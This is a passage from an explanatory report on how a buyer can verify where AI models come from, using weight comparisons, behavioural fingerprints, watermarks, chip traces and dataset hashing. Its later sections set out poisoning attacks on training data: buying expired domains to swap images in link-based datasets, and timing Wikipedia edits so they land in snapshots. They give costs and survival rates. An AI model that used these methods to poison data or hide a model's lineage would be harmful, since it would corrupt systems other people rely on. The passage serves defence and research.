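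This pattern appears across groups of models, but a contractor usually needs an answer about one model. With Cisco's method, both the Qwen-based models and those built on NVIDIA's own weights had between one and five Qwen neighbours out of 15. A Nemotron model with three Qwen neighbours could therefore belong to either group, judging by that number alone. In the VAIL results, NVIDIA's own-weight models had more Qwen neighbours than the catalogue average, possibly because NVIDIA also used Qwen to produce training data. Chang and colleagues could not separate that explanation from differences between the catalogues. They say similarity is a reason to investigate but does not prove descent.

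The study also drew its groups from NVIDIA's documentation. It shows that traces of a disclosed parent model can survive a change of publisher, but it provides much less evidence of how often publishers fail to disclose one.

Whether an origin rule makes sense depends on which risk it is meant to reduce. Chang and colleagues argue that a rule about data leaving the country should depend on who hosts the model, who receives the data and who can update the model. A rule about inherited flaws should depend on the lineage of the weights and training data, and on tests of the model's behaviour. Sanctions and industrial policy can use the publisher's nationality directly, because nationality is what they target. The DeepSeek order combines the first two concerns in one prohibition. This does little harm in the case of DeepSeek's app and hosted service, since the concern about data leaving the country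 is enough to justify prohibiting them. For a distant descendant of a DeepSeek model, run offline, the remaining argument is that a flaw may have survived in the weights, and lineage shows only how it could have been passed down.

Both companies have a commercial interest in the conclusion, since Cisco sells AI security products and VAIL makes model fingerprints. The distinction between where a model is hosted and which models it derives from is valid even without their data.

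A model's origin could soon matter under Chinese rules as well. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes draft rules from October 2026 that would restrict the export of some advanced models, including those with two trillion or more weights. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technologies would remain eligible for export. The clinic firm's small model would be far below that size, but a firm that builds on a large Chinese model might be unable to get the next version.

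### What a contractor can reasonably do

Suppose a civilian federal agency runs one of the clinics, and the firm's contract contains the reporting clauses. The firm has to inquire whether C is a product "developed using DeepSeek implementations". It searches its AIBOMs for "DeepSeek" and finds nothing, but this is weak evidence that DeepSeek wasn't used, because the field for other models that generated training data is marked "unknown".

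Next, the firm can write to the makers of A and B and the uploader of C to request evidence. Cisco suggests covering base models, methods of derivation, major datasets, distillation teachers, licences and anyone who keeps access after release. The firm can file the replies with the AIBOM. A's maker may well have a compliance department that answers, but the uploader of C may never reply.

The firm then has to ask its lawyers and the agency whether an inquiry that ends in "unknown" was reasonable enough. For that customer, it may be cheaper to avoid the question by getting B from its makers and quantising it in-house. That would remove one unknown party from the chain and let the firm fill in two of the table's empty fields, the exact version of B and the build of the quantising program. The firm would still rely on the makers of B for everything further back.

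## Testing a claim about a model's parentage

The clinic firm's records list A as the parent of B and B as the parent of C, but so far both entries are unverified claims. A buyer can often test such a claim. The evidence can be overwhelming if the buyer has the weights, but it is usually weaker if the buyer can only put questions to the model. It makes sense to look first for a name that someone forgot to remove, because this exposed the base model in two well-known cases in March 2026.

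### Names left in the files

The code-editor company Cursor launched Composer 2 as its own coding model without mentioning a base model. A model identifier pointed to Kimi, the open-weight family from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026), users spotted references to Kimi and pressed Cursor, which confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) instead credits Moonshot's employees with the discovery.

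Aman Sanger, a co-founder of Cursor, called the omission "a miss" and promised to name the base model next time. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and described an authorised commercial partnership, with Fireworks AI hosting the model. So Cursor seems to have had the right to use K2.5, but it had not told its customers that it was doing so.

The share of Composer 2 that comes from Kimi is less clear. Lee Robinson of Cursor put it at about a quarter. eWeek interprets this as a quarter of the computing power used to make the final model, while The Decoder interprets it as a quarter of the pretraining. If eWeek is right, Cursor used about three times as much computing power as Moonshot used on the base. That is far above the one-third at which the European Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies a model as a new provider. Kimi would still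 be Composer 2's parent, and Composer 2 could have inherited a fault from it.

In the other case, the Japanese internet company Rakuten released Rakuten AI 3.0 on 17 March, with a government programme paying part of the training cost. Rakuten (2026) presented it as Japan's largest high-performance model and credited "the best from the open source community" without naming anyone. World Journal's *日最強「國產大模型」被扒全是中國代碼 中網民酸：又贏麻了*, which relays a Chinese news site, reports that some Japanese users grew suspicious when the model gave China's claim to disputed islands alongside Japan's claim, and then found DeepSeek V3 named in the configuration file. Rakuten added a file with DeepSeek's copyright notice after users pointed out its absence, but had not replied publicly when the article appeared. In September, Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* treated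 it as established that Rakuten's model was built on DeepSeek, and added that Abeja, a lab in the same government programme, had built its model on Alibaba's Qwen.

The answers about the islands were weak evidence, since any model trained on a broad range of text might describe both claims. The configuration file was much stronger evidence. Rakuten's model card also gives the same figures as DeepSeek V3: 671 billion weights in total and 37 billion active for each token. But these matches only show a shared design, and a company can train new weights for somebody else's design. The copyright notice reduces the doubt, because Rakuten had little reason to add it unless it had copied something of DeepSeek's. Both models are public, so anyone with enough storage could settle the question by comparing the weights.

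Another company's name in a model's identifiers or configuration files is useful evidence of where the model came from, but we can infer very little from its absence because anyone can edit them.

### Comparing two models' weights

A model's weights are harder to disguise than its name, because traces of their random starting values remain after training. A model trained from scratch starts with random weights, while a fine-tuned model starts with its parent's trained weights, so the parent and the fine-tuned model both come from the same random values.

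*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) builds a statistical test on this. Its null hypothesis, the assumption the test may reject, is that the two models' weights are independent, as they are when each model had its own random start. Two models trained on identical data from separate starts count as independent, as do a teacher and a student distilled from it.

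The test looks at the hidden units inside a layer. A typical layer turns its input into a list of h intermediate numbers and then combines them into its output. Each number is a hidden unit with its own row of weights. The order of the units does not affect what the model does. For example, swapping units 3 and 7, along with all the weights attached to them, would not change the layer's output.

Random initialisation puts a model's units in no particular order, and the usual training methods treat every unit alike. Two independently trained models would therefore have similar units in the same positions only by chance. Fine-tuning adjusts each unit without moving it, so unit 12 of the child still resembles unit 12 of the parent, as do thousands of other units.

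The calculation has five steps:

1. Take the same weight matrix from the same layer of each model, with one row per hidden unit.
2. Compute the cosine similarity of every row a in one model with every row b in the other. This is a·b / (|a||b|), which equals 1 if the rows point in the same direction and is usually near 0 if they are unrelated.
3. Pair off the units one to one so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
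4. For each unit, find d, the difference between its own number and its partner's. Then compute Spearman's rank correlation, r = 1 − 6Σd² / (h(h² − 1)).
5. Convert r into t = r√((h − 2) / (1 − r²)), and look up t in the t-distribution with h − 2 degrees of freedom. The result is a p-value, the chance that two independent models would agree at least this well.

Suppose a layer has only ten units and the matching swaps two adjacent pairs:

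| Unit in one model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner in the other | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| d² | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The squares add up to 4, so r = 1 − 24/990, or about 0.976, and t is about 12.6. The t-distribution gives a p-value of roughly 7 in 10 million, which is too small because the t formula is a poor approximation with so few units. Only 38 of the 3,628,800 possible orders of ten units come at least this close to a perfect match, so the exact p-value is about 1 in 95,000. Real layers have thousands of units, and for related models the p-value is so small that the approximation does not affect the conclusion.

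Fisher's method then combines the p-values from each layer. If the models are independent, −2 times the sum of the logarithms of the p-values follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom per layer. Two layers with p-values of 0.01 each would give a combined p-value of about 0.001.

Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture and publicly documented parentage. They make 210 pairs, 69 of them related, and the test identified all 69. Here are some of the comparisons with Llama 2 7B:

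| Model | Related to Llama 2? | Difference in outputs (log scale) | p-value from weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B (the original) | No | −11.10 | 0.60 |
| Amber | No | −10.69 | 0.36 |
| Code Llama 7B | Yes | −10.62 | Too small for standard computer arithmetic |
| Llemma 7B | Yes | −10.24 | Too small for standard computer arithmetic |

A lower number in the third column means more similar outputs. Judged by outputs alone, the two unrelated models look closer to Llama 2 than its own descendants do. Comparing weights correctly links even Llemma to Llama 2, although Llemma was trained on a further 750 billion tokens, 37.5% as many as Llama 2 itself. This suggests that heavy further training, like Composer 2's, need not hide a model's base from someone who has the weights. The test also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, to Llama 2 70B.

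Zhu and colleagues checked whether the test merely detects similar training. They trained two models from scratch on the same data with the same method, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. The 16 p-values they report for this pair range from 0.03 to 0.93, about what chance would produce.

### Models with an altered architecture

The basic test needs two models with the same architecture, and someone who deliberately alters the weights can defeat it. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second version. In many current models, each hidden unit multiplies two values, called "gate" and "up". The second version feeds the same text to both models and matches their units twice, once by gate values and once by up values. In related models, the two matchings agree. This version works even if the units have been reordered or the two models' layers have different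 widths.

There is no proof that the p-values from this version are valid. On the 141 unrelated pairs, they were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as valid p-values should be, and on the related pairs they were practically zero. The researchers also retrained individual layers of a Llama 2 derivative from scratch, and the test still detected the link.

The test can also show which part of the original model each part of a derived model came from. Meta made Llama 3.2-3B by pruning Llama 3.1-8B, which means cutting parts of it away. The test matched each of the smaller model's 28 blocks of layers to the block it came from in the larger model. In the first block, the 8,192 hidden units that Meta kept were spread across the original 14,336. A firm tracing a defect could use the test to find out whether a smaller model contains the affected layers.

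Neither version of the test can distinguish a parent from a sibling, which is a problem for a contractor trying to comply with the DeepSeek order. Suppose the test shows that C is related to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. DeepSeek made that model from Qwen's weights, so C could be descended from DeepSeek's model or could have come from Qwen by another route. The contractor would also have to compare C with the Qwen base and see which is closer. Sometimes the two candidates are too similar for a comparison of weights to show which one C came from.

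### Checking C against B

The clinic firm's question is simpler because the suspected parent is already named. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a free tool that could answer most of it. For a model with 7 billion weights, the tool reads 100–300 megabytes instead of the full 15 gigabytes. It samples the same positions in every model of the same shape, so it can compare the samples number by number. It can also read GGUF files like C by reversing the quantisation at those positions. A 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the original and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape.

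If the uploader had quantised an unrelated model and labelled it B, the firm would find out in minutes. But at 4 bits, rounding changes the weights about as much as light fine-tuning does, so the tool cannot detect whether somebody lightly fine-tuned B before quantising it, perhaps to plant a backdoor. Repeating the quantisation and comparing hashes is a much stricter check, if the firm knows enough to do it.

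Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on 13 derived models with well-documented parents. It ranked the right parent first every time, and none of 107 unrelated pairs reached the threshold for reporting a match. They caution that the test was small and does not rule out errors. The tool also has gaps that they knew about in advance. For example, it returned "no match" for SOLAR-10.7B, whose makers expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers. A "no match" result should therefore not be recorded in an AIBOM as "independent".

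### Recovering the recipe of a merge

If B turned out to be a merge, the firm would want to know what went into it. A simple merge mixes its parents in fixed proportions, and someone with the merged model and both parents can work those out. Take three weights from an invented merge of parents P and Q:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| Q | 1.10 | 1.80 | 3.20 |
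| Merged model, M | 1.03 | 1.95 | 3.06 |
| Q − P | 0.10 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| M − P | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.06 |

The merger used 30% of Q and 70% of P, but a little training afterwards moved the second weight from 1.94 to 1.95. Taken one at a time, the weights suggest that Q's share was 30%, 25% and 30%. Least squares finds the single share β that makes the total squared error smallest:

β = Σ(Q − P)(M − P) / Σ(Q − P)² = 0.025 / 0.09 ≈ 0.28

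Q's share is therefore about 28% and P's about 72%. modelDNA does the same with around 500,000 sampled weights, so small random changes mostly cancel out.

The calculation uses differences because P and Q usually come from the same base and are almost identical. If the shares could take any values, very different shares would fit the raw weights about equally well. Requiring the shares to add up to 1 removes what the parents have in common and leaves only the changes from each parent's own fine-tuning. Those changes tend to point in unrelated directions, so the shares are much easier to separate.

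Monarch-7B is a merge of three models with published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the tool recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. It still labelled the result ambiguous, because two of the parents were nearly indistinguishable and the merging method had added so much noise that the fit was no better than it would be for some models that are not merges. That label seems right for a tool whose output may be used in a dispute.

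The method also needs the true parent to be among the candidates it is given. When Bin Adil and Aamir gave the tool the true parent of AlphaMonarch-7B and two decoys, it assigned 100% to the parent. When they left the parent out, it assigned 44% to one grandparent, which reflects shared ancestry rather than how anyone built the model. The clinic firm would therefore need a good idea of B's possible parents before it could interpret the percentages.

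### When only the answers are available

Cursor offers Composer 2 only as a service, so nobody outside Cursor and its partners can compare the model's weights with Kimi's. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for such cases that needs only queries to the suspect model. A palimpsest is a reused parchment on which the erased earlier writing often remains faintly visible.

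Language models memorise some of their training text, and text from late in training leaves a stronger trace than text from early on. The original developer takes examples from its own training data and measures the likelihood the suspect model assigns to each one. If the suspect descends from the developer's model, the likelihoods tend to rise with the examples' position in the training order. The developer again measures this relationship with Spearman's rank correlation. The p-values are exact because developers normally shuffle their data at random, so the likelihoods from a model unconnected to that training run can't depend on the order, even if it learned from exactly the same texts.

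The correlations are small, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many examples. With a correlation of 0.01, 1,000 examples give a t of about 0.3, which is not statistically significant, while a million give a t of about 10 and a p-value below 10⁻²². Some texts are easier to predict than others, which adds noise. Subtracting an unrelated reference model's likelihoods removes much of this noise and reduces the number of queries needed about tenfold.

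Kuditipudi and colleagues applied the test to more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo, two families with public training data. The p-value was at most 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. Four of the exceptions came from Pythia models with 1.4 billion weights, the smallest Pythia size in the test. The test failed to detect the three with the weakest results, and fine-tuning had made those models much worse at predicting their original training text.

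The test also revealed an error in the documentation of pythia-2.8b-deduped, a well-known model. Its name and model card indicate that it was trained on a deduplicated version of its dataset, but its likelihoods followed the order of the version with duplicates (p = 10⁻⁶⁰). Many researchers have used this model to study training, apparently without noticing the error. An AIBOM that based its dataset entry on the model card would have contained the same error.

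The test's main drawback is that whoever runs it needs the training data in its original order. Few companies publish this, so in practice the test is mostly useful to developers checking whether someone else is using their model. The clinic firm could not run it on C, though A's maker could. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could let outsiders verify a result by disclosing only part of the order, such as the sequence of the Wikipedia articles. This disclosure would be worth requesting in a contract with a large supplier.

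The test is harder if the developer cannot query the suspect model and has only text that it produced. One version of the test needs several hundred thousand tokens of that text. Another can work with a few hundred, but the developer has to retrain the last part of its own model several times on reshuffled data.

### Shared mistakes as evidence

*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) presents a method that does not require training data. The name comes from the study of manuscripts, where scholars work out which copy came from which from the variants they share. The method applies this idea to wrong answers in multiple-choice tests.

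The method starts with 3,000 public exam questions and selects 40 that the source model answers wrongly. For each question, the source must choose the same wrong answer by a clear margin when the options are reordered, and an unrelated model must rarely choose that answer. The tester then gives the suspect model the 40 questions, again with the options in several orders, and counts how often it makes the same mistakes. Selecting the questions takes about four and a half minutes on one graphics processor, and testing a suspect takes 38 seconds.

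Across 770 pairs of models, 98 of them related, Stemma detected 87.8% of the related pairs at a threshold that falsely matched 1% of the unrelated pairs. The best of four older methods detected 19.4% at the same rate of false matches. Much of that difference arose because many source models got plain text while the suspect models got a chat format, which made the older methods much less accurate. When every model got plain text, the best older method detected 81.6% and Stemma 89.8%. Stemma's main advantage is therefore that it copes with the unknown settings of a real service, which an outsider can't control.

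Stemma requires far fewer resources than Kuditipudi and colleagues' test and is easier to arrange, but it provides weaker evidence. Its 1% error rate was estimated from one set of models, while the other test's p-values, which are based on training order, are valid for any unrelated model. Zhang and colleagues also did not test suspect models whose owners were trying to evade the method.

### How a high score can accuse the wrong company

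A 1% rate of false matches becomes a problem when someone screens many models. Suppose a developer checks 1,000 services and ten of them really use its model. At Stemma's measured rates, the developer would correctly identify about nine and falsely accuse about ten, so more than half of its accusations would be wrong. Zhang and colleagues warn that false positives can cause legal and reputational harm, and that nobody should use a Stemma score as the only basis for enforcement.

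The dispute over Huawei's Pangu model shows how hard it is to interpret a single score. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, an anonymous group published an analysis in July 2025 that compared Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group measured how widely the attention weights in each layer were spread around their average. It then compared how this spread varied across the layers of the two models and found a correlation of 0.927. Huawei denied deriving Pangu from Qwen. The group's repository later went offline, and no neutral party could repeat the analysis.

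The score of 0.927 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same measure gives roughly 0.3–0.7 for unrelated models. It should therefore be compared with 0.7 rather than zero. The suspicion was still reasonable, since the score is well above that range and the group reported scores above 0.9 for models known to be derived.

The published evidence neither confirms nor refutes Huawei's denial. The group's measure reduces each layer to a single number per type of weight, and two companies that use similar designs and training recipes might get similar curves. The range for unrelated models also depends on which models the group compared. Zhu and colleagues' second test would suit this kind of dispute better, because it compares thousands of individual units and can handle different architectures.

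Some similarity measures routinely give high scores to unrelated models. REEF, an earlier method, compares the internal activity of two models on the same inputs and treats scores below 0.5 as a sign that they are unrelated. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, applied a corrected form of the measure to seven models that were not derived from one another, and every pair scored between 0.61 and 0.80. When the weights were randomly reset, most pairs scored between 0.31 and 0.54, so training seems to make models more alike. One small Qwen model scored higher with a separately trained Qwen model (0.685) than with its own instruction-tuned version (0.674).

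The uncorrected measure did worse, scoring 0.976 when Tang and colleagues compared two sets of random numbers with 200 samples and 8,192 dimensions. The correction lowered the score to 0.001. Anyone who receives an accusation based on a similarity score should therefore ask what unrelated models score on the same measure, with the same number of samples and preferably the same architecture.

### Distilled and disguised models

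None of the weight tests can detect distillation, because a student's weights are independent of its teacher's even if it has picked up some of the teacher's traits. A contractor therefore can't use a clean result from Zhu and colleagues' test to determine whether DeepSeek's models generated part of C's training data.

Tests of behaviour may in principle be better at detecting distillation, and Stemma's benchmark counts distilled models as related to their source. But models described as distilled often started from another model's weights too, as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B did. Success with such models would not show that a test can detect distillation when no weights were reused.

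A developer can mark a model before release to help detect whether others have distilled it. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Ownership*, fine-tune a model so that its conclusions in one field, such as medical diagnosis, follow a private set of patterns. The patterns concern how the parts of a sentence relate in meaning, so rewording does not easily remove them. To test a suspect model, the developer asks it 100 ordinary questions from that field and claims a match if more than 22 of its conclusions fit a pattern.

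The mark survived in all 57 combinations of model and condition that Sun and colleagues tried, and no unmarked model triggered a match. Models distilled from a marked model also inherited the mark, even when only 5% of their distillation data came from the marked field. But marking doesn't help with the many models that developers have already released unmarked. Buyers also have to rely on the developer to run the test, because the developer has to keep the patterns secret and no one else can run it.

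These tests may fail when someone deliberately disguises a model's origin. Bin Adil and Aamir cite published attacks that defeated fingerprints previously thought robust, and they don't claim that modelDNA would withstand someone willing to retrain a model to hide its parent. Combining several kinds of evidence makes evasion harder, because a change that hides one trace may leave another. The tests are therefore most reliable when uploaders were careless or just didn't name the parent, which probably explains most missing parents, since the base_model field is optional. A negative result is much weaker evidence when the supplier has a strong motive to conceal a parent.

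### Chip types and what they prove

A model's random starting values can also reveal what type of chip generated them. On 12 November 2026, Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* reported an analysis of the published weights of Chinese models. The study recovered traces of each model's starting values and searched for the chip type and random seed that would reproduce them. Six models released since April by DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Blackwell, a generation of NVIDIA chips that companies may not export to China without a US licence. Earlier models from the same companies matched the previous generation.

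The match itself looks solid. The method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. The search covered about 6 trillion combinations, so some would fit well by luck. By the study's estimate, the best lucky match would reach about 8 sigma (standard deviations above the average). The strongest evidence for each of the six models ranged from 49 to 1,385 sigma. For two of the models, the study also reproduced the match on physical Blackwell chips.

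According to the study, the evidence identifies the hardware that created the initial weights, and supports but does not prove the inference that the same hardware did the training. The title and opening go much further, encouraging readers to conclude that Chinese companies obtained restricted chips and trained their models on them. But creating the initial weights is a brief job at the start of a process that lasts months, and a company could do it on one type of chip and train on another. Unemployment Labs estimates that each training run needed roughly 500 to 3,000 Blackwell chips, assuming the same kind of chip did both jobs.

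The weights also cannot show where the chips were. A Chinese company could use chips that were never shipped to China. The study mentions a press report of about 36,000 Blackwell chips going into a site in Malaysia for ByteDance, another Chinese company. Unemployment Labs states that its findings don't establish the chips' location, how the companies got access or whether anyone broke export rules. It also could not completely rule out specially configured AMD chips for five of the six models, though it considers them very unlikely.

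An official could reasonably cite the study as a reason to ask the four companies for purchase or rental records, but not as proof of smuggling, because the weights cannot prove that.

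## Fixing a dataset's contents so that later changes show

The clinic firm's bill of materials describes dataset D as "public web text", with no version or hash. Even if the makers of B gave the firm D's name and a public download page, the firm couldn't be sure what data B was trained on, because a dataset's contents can change while its name stays the same.

Many of the largest datasets are lists of links. LAION-5B, which developers used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion, is a table of about five billion web addresses, each with a caption. Users have to download the images from the original websites. This spares the publisher from storing several hundred terabytes of images, but two teams who download LAION-5B a year apart get different images. *Pew Research on Link Rot* (DSHR's Blog, 2024) distinguishes link rot, when an address stops working, from content drift, when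 it delivers something different from before. Drift is the bigger worry for training because the download still succeeds, so the software doesn't report an error.

Downloaders also introduce differences. Incidents1M, a set of labelled photographs, also consists of links. *Theia* (2026) set a target of exactly 100,000 working images from it, so its program replaced each permanently dead link with one of the 1.7 million left over. This is a sensible way to reach a target, but a second team running the same program a year later would probably get a different 100,000 images.

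Datasets downloaded as ordinary files change too. *From Bugs to Benchmarks* (2025), a survey of software-defect datasets, found that 11.9% had changed since publication and 6.6% had disappeared. Cesarano and Monperrus add that a supplier can change how it cleans data, or a crawler can change how it removes duplicates, without issuing a new version number to alert downstream users.

### Buying the domain behind an image

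Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, were the first to show that an attacker could exploit these changes cheaply. The holder of a domain name pays a recurring fee, and if the payments stop, anyone can register the name. An attacker who registers it controls what every listed address on that domain returns. The attacker can't edit the captions, which are in the published table, but can replace the pictures that go with them. The researchers call this split-view poisoning, because later users get a different view of the dataset from the one its maintainer saw.

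To measure the opportunity, they looked up every domain in ten datasets from two data centres, in May and again in August 2022. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups failed. They then checked which of the expired names a registrar had for sale and ranked them by the number of images per dollar. These are some of the results, including the number of complete downloads they later observed:

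| Dataset | Released | Items (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Downloads a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.1 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | at least 7 |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | at least 0.17% | at least 3 |
| Conceptual Captions (CC3M) | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | at least 29 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | at least 10 |
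| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | at least 5 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | at least 7 |

The best-known figure from the study is that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. The price covers one year's registration at Google Domains' July 2023 rates, so it reflects what the attack cost then. The percentages are also rough. Elsewhere, the paper gives a range of 0.02–0.79% for $1,000, which does not quite match the table. Neither uncertainty affects the conclusion much, because the amounts are tiny and the researchers' simulation succeeded with only 1,000 altered images.

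Older datasets were generally easier targets, but a new one could be vulnerable the day it was released. COYO-700M came out during the study, and the researchers found that $1,000 would already have bought expired domains hosting 0.1% of its images. Collecting the links had taken nearly a year, long enough for some of the earliest domains to expire.

An attacker also needs people to keep downloading the dataset. Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests that arrived, returning an error instead of an image. They counted a download only if one internet address requested at least 90% of the files they controlled for that dataset, and if most of that address's requests were for those files. Even by this strict count, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months.

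They found no sign that anyone had carried out the attack. In CC3M, for which they had the original images, one domain had both a new owner and different images, and the new owner was serving advertisements. For LAION-400M they could examine only a sample of domains, so they might have missed a small attack there.

### Editing an encyclopedia just before a snapshot

Developers train on the complete snapshots that Wikipedia publishes of its text, so a dataset built from Wikipedia doesn't depend on live links. Volunteers often remove vandalism within minutes, so a malicious edit made at a random moment will probably be gone before the next snapshot. Carlini and colleagues worked out how to time an edit so that the snapshot captures it before volunteers remove it.

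The English snapshot began on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day. Several programs worked in parallel, each going through its share of the articles in order of their ID numbers, at much the same speed every time. Wikipedia also published the start time. An attacker could therefore estimate when a program would reach a particular article:

expected time = start of this snapshot + (time the article was reached last time − start of last snapshot)

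If the last Wikipedia snapshot began at midnight and reached an article at 09:40, and the new one begins at 00:10, an attacker can expect it to reach that article at about 09:50. The estimate was usually right to within about 30 minutes. Wikipedia doesn't publish the exact time for each article, so the researchers inferred the earlier times from which edits had made it into the snapshot, which added as much as another half-hour of error. About 32% of the reversions they studied came more than an hour after the edit, so a volunteer might remove the false text at 11:00, after the snapshot had already saved it.

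Carlini and colleagues combined the timing errors with the speed of reversions to estimate that 6.5% of malicious edits to English Wikipedia would survive into the snapshot. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, and the median across languages was 8.2%. They made no edits themselves, and they expect blocked accounts and limits on editing speed would keep a real attacker well below these rates.

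How much Wikipedia matters also depends on the training set. It supplied more than 75% of the words used to train BERT, a language model from 2018. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) puts it at only 0.067% of the documents in a modern collection. An attacker who controlled the full 6.5% of Wikipedia would therefore control about 0.004% of such a collection.

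### What the maintainers changed

For datasets made of links, Carlini and colleagues recommended publishing a SHA-256 hash of each image, so that the downloading program can discard any image that has changed. CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B adopted this. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests to their domains.

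Hashes protect a dataset only if someone checks them. FaceScrub and PubFig, two older sets of face photographs, already had hashes when the study began, but the researchers found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset checked them. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

The researchers proposed two changes for Wikipedia. The first was to take snapshots of the articles in random order over 24 hours. Because volunteers took 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, this would protect about 89.5% of articles from malicious edits timed to land just before a snapshot. The second was to hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections from trusted moderators before releasing it. The researchers estimate that moderators reverse about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia,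 acknowledged the weakness, but the researchers do not report that it changed the process.

Nobody appears to have repeated the count of buyable domains since. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) has the closest recent measurement. It tried to download a random 12.8 million items from DataComp CommonPool, a later dataset of image links. Every link had worked in March 2023, but 21.4% failed by April 2025. More than half of the failures, about 1.5 million, were on websites from which nothing in the sample would download. Some of those sites have lapsed, but others still have owners and had blocked the crawler or put up a login page, so the figure doesn't show what share an attacker could buy.

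### A Merkle tree for dataset D

The makers of B could have fixed D's contents before they trained on it. The procedure is as follows:

1. Download every item and keep the files, so that nobody has to fetch them again.
2. Hash each item together with its record: its identifier, label, source address, licence and date of collection.
3. Combine the hashes in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until one hash remains. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the last hash is its root.
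4. Publish the root, with the date, somewhere the dataset's owner can't later rewrite.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 whenever a filter or an edit produces a new version, and record what the filter did.

Suppose D has only four items, all web pages about medicines, and its makers compute the tree in June. The owner of the third page then deletes a warning about taking two drugs together. In December somebody downloads D again and recomputes the tree. The hashes here are invented and shortened to four characters.

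| Part of the tree | Computed from | June | December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf 1 | Item 1 | 3fa9 | 3fa9 |
| Leaf 2 | Item 2 | c07e | c07e |
| Leaf 3 | Item 3 | 58d1 | **e6b4** |
| Leaf 4 | Item 4 | 914c | 914c |
| Left branch | Leaves 1 and 2 | a2f0 | a2f0 |
| Right branch | Leaves 3 and 4 | 7bd3 | **0c95** |
| Root | Both branches | d46e | **19fa** |

The roots differ, so the December copy differs from the June version of D. The left branches match, so items 1 and 2 are unchanged. The right branches differ, and below them leaf 4 matches but leaf 3 doesn't, so the change is in item 3. In a set of a billion items, the same search would take about 30 levels.

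The root alone shows that D has changed, but finding the changed item also requires the June leaves and branches. At 32 bytes each, five billion leaves take up 160 gigabytes, less than a thousandth of the space that LAION-5B's images would need.

A tree also lets the owner prove that one item was in the dataset without handing over the rest. For item 3, the owner supplies the page, leaf 4 and the left branch. The checker hashes the page to get leaf 3, then combines it with leaf 4 to get the right branch. Combining the two branches gives a root, which the checker compares with the published one. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) notes that the number of hashes in such a proof grows only with the logarithm of the dataset's size. A proof for a dataset of five billion items would need 33 hashes, or about a kilobyte. If the dataset is small and its owner can share it freely, a signed list of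 hashes like the manifest for model C works just as well.

Several recent designs differ mainly in what they put in each leaf. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) includes the label, so changing "safe" to "unsafe" alters the root even if the file stays the same. *OVIG* (2026) includes the item's position, which also fixes the order of the data. But inserting one item near the beginning then changes every later leaf, so comparing two versions no longer isolates the change. Using a permanent identifier for each item instead of its position avoids this in a dataset that will grow.

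The root has to be kept where nobody who might want to alter the data can change it. *Poisoned Acoustics* suggests an append-only log, such as the public ones that record website certificates, and has the training program exit before training if the data's root doesn't match the logged one. A root on the dataset's own download page gives much less protection, for the same reason as a hash copied from a model hub's page. The root also has to be recorded before training. If B's makers hashed D only after the clinic firm asked about it, the root would reveal any later changes to D but not what D contained when they trained B.

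### Recording what the filters removed

Developers rarely train on data exactly as they collected it. According to Hong and colleagues, CommonPool's curators downloaded 16.8 billion samples and published 12.8 billion, after removing the rest with filters for offensive material and a search for overlap with test sets. Someone who had the original links but not those filters could not reconstruct the published set.

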